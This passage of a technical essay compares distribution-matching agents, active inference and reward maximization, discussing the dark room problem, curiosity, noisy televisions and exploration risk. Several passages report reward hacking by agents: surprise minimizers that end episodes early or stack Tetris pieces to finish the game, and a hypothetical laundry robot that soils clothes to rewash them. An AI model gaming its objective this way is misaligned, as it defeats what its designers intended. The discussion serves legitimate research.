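The post gives two reasons for treating the entropy as fixed. The first is that thermodynamics limits how far an agent can reduce the entropy of the world. The second is a mathematical device for cases where an agent can decide something by flipping a coin or rolling a die. We describe the world so that both the flip and the roll always happen, and the agent only chooses which one to use. The total entropy is then the same whichever it chooses.

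To apply this device to the delivery robot, suppose a ten-sided die rolls before every delivery and the target covers both the parcel and the die. In the target, parcels arrive intact 90% of the time and broken 10% of the time, every face is equally likely, and the parcel's fate is independent of the die. If the robot ignores the die and delivers everything intact, its divergence is 0.105 nats. If it breaks the parcel whenever the die shows ten, its divergence is 0.325 nats, because the parcel's fate then depends on the die. These are the maximizer's scores for the same two behaviours with the sign reversed. The first divergence is lower, so the robot stops breaking parcels. The device turns a maximizer into a matcher, but of a larger target, for which the agent's own randomness has no value. A robot whose target covers only parcels still has a reason to use the die.

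Daniel Kokotajlo also asked in the comments how the result could hold for a utility with no upper bound, such as the number of paperclips. johnswentworth replied that the probabilities in τ then add up to infinity, so τ is not a proper distribution, but one can still calculate how many more bits one outcome takes than another. That is enough for a maximizer, which only compares outcomes, but a matcher needs a proper distribution to match. A reward of this kind gives one only if the base makes large numbers of paperclips improbable fast enough to compensate.

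### The comparison with microeconomics

Some proponents of active inference make the reverse claim, that expected utility theory is a special case of active inference. In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) tested this claim against expected utility as economists use it, where an agent's utility need not be proportional to its reward. For example, someone who values each extra dollar less than the one before is risk-averse and will prefer a certain 50 dollars to an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing.

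In one of Kuhn's examples, a paraglider chooses between two mountains. The first is 1 km high and the climb succeeds 60% of the time. The second is 1.5 km high and the climb succeeds 40% of the time. A failed climb earns nothing. Both climbs have an expected height of 0.6 km and the same spread of probabilities, so an active inference agent with a target proportional to exp(height) is indifferent. A risk-averse agent prefers the first mountain and a risk-loving agent prefers the second. An active inference agent could copy either of them if its target were proportional to exp(utility) instead. Kuhn doubts that this fits the philosophy behind active inference, which avoids subjective utilities, but the mathematics allows it.

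Kuhn also corrects an unfair comparison. In a standard test, an agent in a T-shaped maze can gamble on one of two arms, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a penalty of 1, or first look at a cue that shows which arm has the reward. If a wrong turn is final, gambling has an expected value of 0 and looking first has a value of 1, so any competent utility maximizer looks first, although some earlier work had reported that an expected utility agent is indifferent to the cue. In a second version, where the agent has time to correct a mistake, gambling and looking first have the same expected reward, and the agent needs a little risk aversion to prefer the cue.

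To connect the two theories, Kuhn uses a model from economics that penalizes deliberation. The agent maximizes expected utility minus 1/β times the KL divergence from a prior distribution that it would follow without deliberating. This objective is the left-hand side of the reward-to-target identity, with β = 1/b. Kuhn takes the solution as the agent's preference distribution, assumes this distribution doesn't depend on the agent's action, and derives the matching objective. When the agent fully observes the world, this objective is the same as active inference's.

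Under partial observation, active inference and the bounded utility maximizer differ by the ambiguity term, which only active inference counts against a plan. Kuhn's equivalence is therefore between matching and a utility maximizer with a KL penalty, and it includes active inference only when the agent observes the full state.

### Why no fixed reward will do

All of these results either keep a KL penalty, hold the entropy fixed or make the target infinitely sharp. Without one of these conditions, the equivalence fails, as the 90/10 target shows. Suppose an intact parcel earns r₁ and a broken one r₀. If a share q of parcels arrives intact, the expected reward is q r₁ + (1 − q) r₀. This is linear in q, so it is highest at q = 1 or q = 0, unless r₁ = r₀, in which case every q is equally good. No choice of r₁ and r₀ therefore makes q = 0.9 the single best share, but a matcher strictly prefers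 it to every other.

Matching a target distribution means minimizing a KL divergence, which is not linear in the probabilities. This makes it a convex Markov decision process, in which the agent minimizes a convex function of how often it visits each state, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a linear one. A reward learner can still solve such problems if someone keeps recalculating the reward as the learner's behaviour changes. For matching, the reward that moves the agent toward the target at any moment is log [τ(x)/p(x)], where τ(x) is the target probability of x and p(x) is the agent's current probability of producing it.

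| Share of parcels arriving intact | Current reward for an intact parcel | Current reward for a broken parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.10 | 2.30 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | −0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | −1.61 |

A broken parcel earns more reward than an intact one when breakage is too rare, and less when it is too common. If we froze the reward in any row except the middle one, a maximizer would settle on breaking every parcel or none. In the middle row, it would have no preference.

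Rewarding whole histories doesn't help, because expected reward is then an average over histories, and no mixture can have a higher expected reward than the best history in it. A fixed reward could make the robot break exactly one parcel in every ten, but it could not make it prefer breaking them at random.

Treating −KL(p ‖ τ) itself as the reward would require the environment to reward the robot according to its probabilities, which cannot be determined from a single delivery. And if a reward may be any function of the agent's probabilities, every objective is a reward, and calling matching "reward maximization" does not help predict what a matcher will do. Matching can still belong to the field of reinforcement learning. Sajid and colleagues point out that some reinforcement learning algorithms, such as state marginal matching, already steer the distribution of visited states towards a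 target. These algorithms count as reinforcement learning because of their methods and origins, although their objective is not a fixed reward.

### The independence axiom

Expected utility theory rests on a few axioms about how an agent ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose rankings satisfy these axioms behaves as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. The important axiom here is independence, which requires that if an agent prefers lottery L to lottery M, it also prefers a mixture of L with any third lottery N to the same mixture of M with N.

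The 90/10 matcher prefers a parcel that is certain to be intact over one that is certain to be broken, since the divergences are 0.105 and 2.303. Now suppose each option occurs with only 10% probability, and the parcel is intact the other 90% of the time. The first mixture is still an intact parcel for certain, with a divergence of 0.105. The second is the 90/10 lottery, with a divergence of zero, so the matcher prefers it. This violates independence, because mixing both options with the same 90% chance of an intact parcel reverses the matcher's preference.

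People also violate independence, sometimes on purpose. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) models a person with stable preferences over lotteries who chooses at random because they prefer a mixture of the options to any option alone. It cites an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which people faced the same question three times in a row, knew it was the same, and still gave different answers. Most later said they had done so deliberately.

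A matcher fits much of this description. One sign of deliberate mixing is that removing one option can lead the agent to choose another less often. Suppose the robot gets its 90/10 mix by driving carefully nine times in ten and throwing the parcel the tenth time. It also knows a fast route that breaks 5% of parcels. If throwing becomes impossible, it gets closest to the target by taking the fast route every time, so careful driving falls from 90% to zero. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that their model always produces some reversals like this, unless the person mixes only between equally good options. Models in which a person's tastes vary at random cannot produce them.

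But their model also requires people to respect dominance: they never choose a lottery when another one gives better outcomes at least as often and sometimes more often. If an intact parcel is simply better than a broken one, then delivering every parcel intact dominates the 90/10 lottery, and a person in their model would never choose that lottery. The model does fit the heating controller, because the owner wants a cool room less often than a mild one but doesn't consider it worse. Deliberate randomization is therefore a reasonable defence of matching only when the outcomes have no fixed ranking, which rules out the robot's case.

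### Tossing the coin again

Decision theorists have a more practical argument for independence, which Schwarz sets out in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* The argument is that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility violates one of the axioms, and that an agent that violates an axiom is disposed to make a series of choices certain to leave it worse off than it could have been.

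*Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) describes the best-known case, a person who likes X and Y equally but prefers to let a coin decide between them. Once the coin has landed, this person has X or Y for certain and would rather toss again. The problem is worse if the person prefers X to Y but prefers the coin toss to both, because they would never willingly carry out Y.

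The 90/10 matcher is in that position. Suppose the robot cares only about the final state of the parcel and rolls a private ten-sided die, planning to break the parcel if it shows ten. If it does show ten, breaking the parcel now has a divergence of 2.303, delivering it intact has 0.105, and rolling again has zero, so the robot rolls again. It would also roll again after any other number, because delivering the parcel intact for certain still has a divergence of 0.105. If each roll uses some electricity, and the robot minds that less than a divergence of 0.105, it will keep rolling and never deliver anything. If it can only roll once, it will ignore a ten and deliver every parcel intact, which gives a divergence of 0.105 when sticking to the plan would have given zero.

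Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, identify two assumptions behind arguments of this kind. The first, consequentialism, is that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The second, reduction, is that an agent values a plan by the final outcomes it leads to, whatever the order of events. An agent that accepts both and violates independence will sometimes make a plan and then prefer to abandon it. It can avoid this by choosing only plans it expects to carry out (being sophisticated) or by sticking to its original plan (being resolute). A sophisticated robot would realize that it won't break the parcel after rolling a ten, so it would skip the roll and deliver everything intact.

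Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects consequentialism. According to Dekel and colleagues, Machina's agent takes into account the risks it has already run, so its later preferences always agree with its plan. After rolling a ten, the robot would consider the whole lottery, including the nine faces that didn't come up. Breaking the parcel completes the 90/10 distribution, with a divergence of zero. Rolling again would lower the overall chance of breakage to 1%, with a divergence of 0.071, and delivering the parcel intact would lower it to zero, with a divergence of 0.105. The robot therefore breaks the parcel, and nobody can make it pay for extra rolls.

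Bradley and Stefánsson give a reason for this kind of resolve when fairness is at stake. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets a good, and the first person wins. A second toss would leave that person with an overall chance of only a quarter. The first toss gave each of them a fair chance, and tossing again would take some of that away. The same reasoning applies to a robot that has to share scarce goods between two households. It is much weaker for broken parcels, because nobody benefits from having had a one-in-ten chance of a breakage. A resolute matcher is consistent in both cases, but it has a good reason to carry out the unwelcome result only when it is sharing goods.

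Bradley and Stefánsson also note that agents who value randomization can have a reason to avoid information. A robot that can't trust itself to be resolute could build a device that rolls the die out of sight and drops the parcel if the die lands on ten. The robot would get its 90/10 distribution as long as it never looked at the die.

### Matching whole histories

A matcher doesn't need resolve if its target covers everything that happens along the way. For a first event x₁ and a second event x₂, the chain rule gives

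KL(p(x₁, x₂) ‖ τ(x₁, x₂)) = KL(p(x₁) ‖ τ(x₁)) + E[KL(p(x₂ | x₁) ‖ τ(x₂ | x₁))]

Once x₁ has happened, the agent can no longer change the first term on the right. The other term is the divergence of the agent's next step from the target given x₁. The original plan already minimized this divergence for each x₁ separately, so the agent has no reason to change the plan. The same argument applies at every later step, so an agent that matches whole histories is dynamically consistent. It still violates independence, but the target determines how much the past matters, and the agent never has to consider risks that it ran and escaped.

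The guarantee covers only what the history includes. If the die is missing from it, the robot can reconsider between the roll and the delivery. If the die is included and the target makes breakage certain after a ten, breaking the parcel is the best match once a ten is rolled, so the robot breaks it. If the target instead treats the die and the parcel as unrelated, the robot has no use for the die, as in the example based on johnswentworth's device. A designer who wants random behaviour from a history matcher therefore has to include the random device in the target and specify what should follow each result, or make sure the agent randomizes and acts in a single step.

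Randomness in the environment can also make a matching agent abandon its plan. Suppose that, with the heating off, the weather would give the owner's room the target distribution at noon: mild half of the time, and cool or warm a quarter of the time each. A controller that only matches the distribution at noon plans overnight to leave the heating off, since that gives a divergence of zero. At eleven it finds the room cool and likely to stay cool. Leaving the heating off now has a divergence of 2 bits and making the room mild has a divergence of 1 bit, so it turns the heating on. Da Costa and colleagues describe a common shortcut for active inference that scores each future time separately in this way. An agent that uses the shortcut and replans every hour can abandon a plan without learning anything it had not allowed for.

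Their step-by-step version of expected free energy avoids the reversal because it compares the next state with the target given the current one. But its target treats each hour as independent of the one before. In the same weather, with a room that never changes between eleven and noon, the plan of leaving the heating off would have an average divergence of 1.5 bits from the start. The controller would be consistent, but it would interfere with a room whose temperature at any given hour already had exactly the distribution the owner wanted. To prevent that, the target would have to include the probability that one cool hour follows another.

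## The dark room problem

In every example so far, somebody wrote down the agent's target distribution. Predictive processing, a family of theories about the brain, appears to do without one. On these theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and its only aim is to keep its prediction errors small. Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* describes how such an agent could achieve this aim too easily, by staying in a dark, silent room and correctly predicting darkness and silence for the rest of its life.

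Friston heard this objection early. A 2009 paper, which a reader quotes in a discussion of *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, reports that friends and colleagues always replied that they should then close their eyes or head for a dark room.

*The Problems with Prediction* sets out the argument in steps. If reducing surprise drives all action, the ideal agent looks for a place without surprising stimuli, ideally one with no stimuli at all. Such a place also has no food or mates, so a creature that behaved this way would die without offspring. Living things don't behave this way, so something other than reducing surprise must drive at least some of what they do.

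### Which objectives lead into the room

Sun and Firestone write that prediction-error minimization can be "hacked". This closely resembles reward hacking, since both kinds of agent get an excellent score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) applies the dark room idea to reward maximizers, whose "dark room" is whichever state gives the most reward. A laundry robot rewarded for cleaning clothes, for example, might soil clean ones in order to wash them again. The robot stays busy and may want more and more clothes, whereas the agent in the dark room does nothing and wants nothing, as long as the room stays quiet by itself.

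How far an objective is open to this failure depends on where its probabilities come from. Let p(o) be the actual distribution of observations and m(o) the probability that the agent's model gives to each. The average surprisal is

E[−log m(o)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ m)

If the agent learns its model from experience, m approaches p and the KL divergence disappears. Only the entropy H(p) remains, and the agent can reduce it to zero by making its observations constant. If m is instead a fixed target τ, the average surprisal is the maximizing objective with its sign reversed. Matching then subtracts the entropy, which leaves KL(p ‖ τ). For the heated room, whose owner wants it mild half of the time and cool or warm a quarter of the time each, the three objectives give these scores in bits, where lower is better:

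| Actual behaviour of the room | Surprisal under a fully learned model | Surprisal under the owner's target | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cool | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always mild | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The owner's mixture | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Any constant temperature satisfies the learner's objective. The maximizer chooses a room that is always mild, so it also settles into a single unchanging condition. The matcher favors the mixture of temperatures in its target, because any constant observation o leaves a divergence of −log τ(o). It would stay in a dark room only if its target put nearly all the probability on darkness.

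### Hunger and expectation

In *What do predictive coders want?*, the philosopher Klein objects to most people's first reply, that hunger would drive the agent out, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. In a passage that Sun and Firestone quote, Klein writes, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". An agent that cares only about prediction error has no reason to prefer being fed to going hungry, as long as it predicts its hunger accurately.

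*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) gives a better answer. The paper is a dialogue in which Thornton speaks for information theory, Friston for physics and Clark for philosophy. Thornton poses a dilemma. If agents take their probabilities from the raw frequencies of sensory data, they should go straight to the nearest dark room. If they can interpret the data however they like, they need not be drawn to the room, but then "reduce surprise" fits almost any behaviour.

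Friston replies that surprise is relative to a model, and that the model includes the creature's body and everything evolution has built into it. Sensory signals have low entropy in the dark, but their average surprisal is high for a creature whose model predicts a rich environment, so the creature leaves at the first opportunity. Animals that evolved in caves stay, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same exception for bats. This has become the standard reply. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats the problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise", and a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives the same reply to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had restated the objection.

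Friston's reply is mathematically sound, since it restores the KL(p ‖ m) term to the average surprisal, but it works only while the creature's model assigns darkness a low probability. Suppose a creature has lived for 1,000 hours, one of them in the dark and the others spread evenly over 32 kinds of scene, and it forms its expectations by counting. A dark hour has a surprisal of about 10 bits and an hour outside about 5, so the creature leaves any dark room. But if someone locks it in one for 31 hours, darkness becomes more probable than any single scene outside. When the door opens, a creature that looks only one hour ahead will stay. Friston's reply therefore needs expectations that experience cannot weaken. A separate problem is why an agent would act on such an expectation instead of revising it.

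Thornton makes a related point with four imaginary robots that film football matches. All of them minimize surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently, and each sees a pink blob in the corner of its image.

- One expects the colours of solid objects under stadium lighting. It crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge.
- One takes its probabilities from the statistics of the image itself, finds blobs normal and does nothing.
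- One expects texture, so it wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- One understands football, recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Clark answers that selection would weed out useless robots, and Friston adds that for any given environment one model has the lowest free energy. That may be enough for animals, since evolution has done the selecting. The designer of an artificial agent has to do it themselves, and the instruction to minimize surprise does not help them choose among the four.

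### Optimistic predictions

Sun and Firestone's article drew two published replies in 2020. The first, *Controlled Optimism* by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, argues that the brain's predictions lean towards good outcomes. An animal in a famine keeps predicting adequate blood sugar, and the mismatch with its actual blood sugar drives it to forage. The brain holds such predictions with high precision, or confidence, and some of them are innate. Others come from habit or from other people and can override the body's predictions, as they do in a hunger striker. When excessive optimism leads to disappointment, the brain trusts the prediction less. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, had already used a simulated agent to reach a compatible view, attributing the paradox to the belief that agents should have accurate models of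 the world.

Optimism does answer Klein's point about hunger, because an agent that firmly predicts being fed will have prediction error for as long as it starves. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond by adding to the room a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat, and equipment for every other bodily need. An agent with only bodily expectations should be happy to stay in this "Homeostatic Room", but most people would want to leave.

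A defender of predictive processing can add optimistic predictions about friends and mountain hikes, but this relies on the wants that the theory was supposed to explain. What counts as optimistic depends on what the agent already wants, and an ascetic's optimistic predictions would be about solitary meditation. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which is friendlier to Friston's approach, also rejects the label "optimistic", because an agent that sought out dark rooms would be optimistic in the same sense. It too would expect to end up in its characteristic state.

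Pessimistic predictions are a further problem for the idea that agents act to make their predictions come true. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to keep watch. If the idea were right, the expectation should lead the person to drink more, and the friends, once warned, should encourage it.

These objections count against replacing desire with prediction in a theory of the human mind. They matter less to an engineer, who can separate the agent's forecasts from its target and treat the target as a preference. The Homeostatic Room is still a practical risk. A delivery robot whose target covers only its battery level, motor temperature and the state of its casing could match that target perfectly without leaving its charging station. The designer has to include deliveries in the target to make the robot go out and deliver.

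### Leaving in order to learn

The other reply appeals to curiosity. *Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, argues that an agent that minimizes prediction error over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, because what it learns now will improve its predictions later. It will therefore leave the dark room and accept more error for a while. Expected free energy expresses this trade-off by giving each plan credit for the information it should yield.

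Seth and colleagues write that the credit for gaining information arises naturally from the mathematics and isn't added ad hoc, but Millidge, who co-wrote their reply, showed in the 2021 thesis that the usual formula adds it separately. Curiosity may be worth building into an agent, but its presence in expected free energy doesn't show that minimizing surprise alone would make an agent leave the room.

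Sun and Firestone ask whether the agent is supposed to minimize its errors over a day, a lifetime or the history of its species. A terminally ill patient who finally takes a long-planned trip has little time left to use better predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter, adds that survival problems are urgent, and that a long-run answer doesn't help when a lion is approaching.

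The choice of period can also weaken the argument of Seth and colleagues. If the scenes outside are random, the creature that learns by counting can't learn to predict them any better. Over 24 hours, total surprisal is 161 bits in the dark room and 120 outside, so a creature that plans one day ahead stays outside. But each hour in the dark makes the next one less surprising. Over 100 hours the totals are 479 and about 500, so a creature that plans that far ahead goes in at once. Looking further ahead favours exploration only when the creature can learn something outside that would lower its surprise later.

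An agent can also run out of things to learn. Hafner and colleagues observed that an active inference agent then settles on a single input, so in a simple world curiosity only delays the agent's retreat to the dark room.

### Surprise minimizers in practice

In *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built agents with the objective criticized in the thought experiment. The agent estimates a distribution from the states it has seen so far in the current episode of a game. Its reward at each step is the log probability of the new state under this estimate. The agent also observes the estimate, so it can learn to make future states familiar as well as to look for states that already are. In the main experiments it receives no other reward.

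Berseth and colleagues argue that the real world is unlike a dark room because disturbances keep arriving, so an agent has to act to keep things predictable. In Tetris, for example, pieces pile up unless the player clears them. On a small board, four squares wide and ten high, their agent learned to play near-perfectly without dying, about as well as an agent trained directly to avoid death. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while boxes flew at it. The game results average six training runs and the humanoid results twelve. Novelty-seeking agents, by contrast, built ever more varied piles in Tetris and jumped off the cliff.

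Berseth and colleagues measured how much an environment rewards this kind of effort by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visited, averaged over three runs. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Game | Random play | Novelty-seeking agent | Surprise-minimizing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Assault | 181.8 | 193.1 | 124.9 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |
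| River Raid | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

In Tetris, the agent removed most of the entropy of random play, which takes skill. In Berzerk, random play was already almost as predictable as the agent could make it, so the agent learned little from the objective. In River Raid, the agent did slightly worse than random play. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

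The paper's appendix describes something closer to the dark room. In Doom, the agents learned to end each episode as soon as possible because a new episode returned them to a familiar starting state, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked pieces into a single tower to finish the game early, so the researchers let the episode continue on a fresh board after each loss. The skills are real, but they appeared after the researchers had stopped the agents from ending episodes early. The humanoid is a partial exception. Its episodes normally ended when it fell, but when Berseth and colleagues fixed their length, it still learned to fall less on the cliff and the pedestal, though it struggled on a treadmill.

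Two of the experiments bear on the replies to the thought experiment. In one, the researchers filled the agent's memory in advance with a picture of a checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged its Tetris pieces to resemble it. This illustrates Friston's reply, in which an agent starts with an expectation and acts to make it true, although every new state enters the same memory and weakens the picture's influence. In the other, enemies chase the agent through a haunted house, where a safe room lies behind doors that move between episodes. The surprise minimizer didn't explore enough to find the safe room. When the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places, it found the room and accepted more surprise early on for much less later. Seth and colleagues describe this trade-off, but here the agent needed the added bonus to make it.

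Later results agree, though the closest replication comes from Berseth's own group. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) trained surprise minimizers five times in each environment. The agents again solved Tetris. In a game with butterflies flying about at random, they caught the butterflies, since a caught butterfly no longer moves. In a maze where nothing moves, they stood still, and in the Atari game Freeway they scored zero. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added the SMiRL reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to the ordinary reward of an agent that sets energy prices, and energy use became steadier. Because the SMiRL reward was a minor addition to an explicit goal, the agent had much less scope to satisfy the whole objective by doing nothing.

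Hugessen and colleagues also built an agent that chooses before each episode whether to minimize or maximize surprise. It learns to prefer whichever choice moves the entropy further from that of random play. This agent solved both Tetris and the maze. But on a large map crowded with butterflies, random movement already caught many of them. Avoiding butterflies therefore changed the entropy more than catching them did, so the agent learned to avoid them. Controlling entropy accomplishes a useful task in some environments but not in others, and the agent's objective does not distinguish between the two.

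### The noisy television

Agents that seek novelty have the opposite weakness. An agent rewarded for unpredictable observations can collect reward endlessly by watching random static on a television. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently when the experiment ran long enough.

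*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) shows why an agent that maximizes the entropy of its observations is so strongly attracted to noise. If no two states produce the same observation, this entropy equals the entropy of the states plus the average entropy of the observations within each state. To maximize the total, the agent should visit each state in proportion to exp(h), where h is the entropy of the observations in that state, in nats. In a house with nine rooms that never change and a tenth with a television that shows 1,000 equally likely pictures, the agent would spend 1,000/1,009 of its time, or 99%, in front of the television.

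A matching agent with a uniform target over those observations has the same objective, so it would behave the same way. The entropy term that keeps it out of the dark room also leads it to the television. If the target were uniform over rooms instead of observations, the agent would spend a tenth of its time in each room.

Whether a curious agent is vulnerable depends on how it measures novelty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and shrinks with learning, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no amount of data removes. Raw prediction error doesn't distinguish between them, so an agent rewarded for it is rewarded for both. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the earliest remedy was to reward only errors that shrink over time, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* still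 pursues a version of it. An active inference agent gets credit only for information about hidden states, so it gains nothing from watching static, provided its model represents the static as random. This condition is hard to meet. According to the maze study, a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the world can cause the same failure even where nothing is truly random, and Fickinger and colleagues describe estimating epistemic uncertainty in large neural networks as a major open problem.

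In their own remedy, two policies take turns controlling one agent. The first seeks situations that will surprise the second, which tries to return to familiar ones. In their example, the second policy learns to lock the door to a room full of randomly moving objects. Hugessen and colleagues note that training two opponents this way can be unstable.

### The dangers of exploring everything

Even well-directed curiosity can destroy an agent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study reward learners that are guaranteed, in any computable environment, to eventually do as well as is possible from wherever they are. They prove that, unless the true environment offers near-maximal reward forever, any event that such an agent retains a chance of causing will eventually happen. The agent will therefore destroy itself unless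 destruction moves permanently out of its reach. Cohen and colleagues call that alternative incapacitation, because an agent with any real power to act can usually destroy itself.

The proof starts from an agent that stops trying some course of action. Some computable environment has behaved exactly like the real one so far but would give maximal reward forever if the agent tried that course of action once more. An agent with the guarantee cannot ignore that environment, so it keeps trying everything. If each try has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a risk of 1%, that limit is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

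Two of the three agents the paper discusses explore by maximizing expected information gain, the quantity that is supposed to lead active inference agents out of the dark room. The theorem doesn't cover active inference agents in general, because they weigh information against preferences and have no such guarantee. An active inference agent can decline an experiment that its model already predicts is dangerous, but it has no such protection against dangers it hasn't yet learned about.

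Giving up the guarantee allows an agent to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI, an idealized reward maximizer that considers every computable environment. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 after that. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 for the safe action, so it never tries again. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable, given what thorough exploration leads to, although the agent may forever receive ½ when it could get 1.

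Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It hands control to a mentor, possibly a human, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops handing over control. The mentor can be bad at the task but must not cause the disaster that the designer fears. They prefer this to having a human veto dangerous actions, because someone who may never cause a complicated, unfamiliar disaster by accident may still fail to recognize one when an agent proposes it.

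## Goals held as predictions: when the agent acts and when it revises

A thirsty creature that predicts it will drink can remove a mismatch between the prediction and the world by finding water or by no longer predicting that it will drink. Sun and Firestone point out that changing the prediction may well be easier, so anyone who explains action as the removal of such mismatches has to explain why creatures act at all. The same problem arises for any agent whose goal is a probability distribution, because KL(p ‖ τ) falls to zero whether the agent changes the actual distribution p to fit the target τ or learning changes τ to fit p.

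Philosophers call this difference direction of fit: a belief should change to match the world, whereas the world should change to match a desire. On the traditional view, named after David Hume, an action needs both a belief and a desire. For example, a person drinks water because they want to quench their thirst and believe that water will do it. In predictive processing, a single prediction serves as both. Whether the goal remains stable then depends on what determines whether the agent revises the prediction or acts to make it true.

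### Predictions that evidence cannot change

Perhaps an agent cannot revise some of its predictions. "I won't die of thirst" is too vague to guide action, but "I drink water when I'm thirsty" might be specific enough. If a thirsty agent can't give up that prediction, it can only remove the mismatch between the prediction and its behavior by drinking.

Klein gives three counterexamples, which Sun and Firestone repeat: a person who learns that the nearby water is unsafe, a person keeping a religious fast and a person on hunger strike. All three are thirsty and don't drink, apparently because they have revised the prediction. A defender could add exceptions to the prediction, but nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals. People would have to learn the exceptions, which they couldn't do if the prediction were unrevisable. With enough exceptions, the prediction would also describe what people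 do without explaining it.

*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) summarizes a later argument by Klein that turns these cases into a dilemma. Predictions must persist despite contrary evidence to produce action, but they must change in response to evidence for the creature to learn that something is no longer worth pursuing. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, can't distinguish these situations, because a long period of thirst without drinking is itself evidence against "I drink water when I'm thirsty". A shipwrecked sailor who followed the rule would gradually lose the goal of drinking as drinking became more urgent.

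The unsafe water is less of a problem if the target covers outcomes instead of actions. Suppose the target assigns high probability to the agent being both hydrated and healthy. When the agent learns that the water is contaminated, it predicts that drinking would make it ill, so it stops drinking without any change in the target. Fasting is harder to handle this way, since the water is safe and the person abstains because of another commitment. The designer of an artificial agent would have to include that commitment in the target from the start or allow the target to change.

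### Precision as the strength of a goal

Van de Cruys and colleagues reject the idea that predictions are either revisable or unrevisable. On their account, predictions resist evidence to different degrees, depending on their precision. For a bell curve, precision is 1 divided by the variance. If a prediction m has precision P and a sensor reading y has precision S, the Bayesian estimate of the true value is

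(P × m + S × y) / (P + S)

Suppose a heating controller predicts that the room is at 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 16.

| Precision of prediction : precision of reading | Controller's estimate | Gap between estimate and reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 16.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 : 1 | 18 | 2 |
| 9 : 1 | 19.6 | 3.6 |

In these models, the remaining gap between the reading and the controller's estimate drives action, so the controller turns up the heating to bring the reading closer to the estimate. A more precise prediction is therefore a stronger goal, but it also makes the controller worse at judging the temperature, because it pulls the estimate towards warm even when the room is cold.

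The main objection in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) is that a single state can't both track where a person's hand is now and set the goal of picking up a mug, because giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the evidence. Predictive models of movement handle this by giving less weight to sensory signals until the movement is complete. But people reaching for something can watch their hand and correct for an unexpected disturbance on the way. *Active inference and speech motor control* repeats the objection. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the nervous system may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they doubt that every level could do without the distinction.

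Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that precise predictions about the body's position are especially suited to triggering movement, and that the brain's model includes expectations about when to act and when to revise predictions. This doesn't explain what sets the precision. Junker and colleagues argue that if people can raise a prediction's precision as they see fit, the explanation assumes the desires it was meant to replace. They also ask how an agent could choose between two equally precise predictions when it can't fulfil both, like the donkey in the old puzzle that stands between two identical bales of hay.

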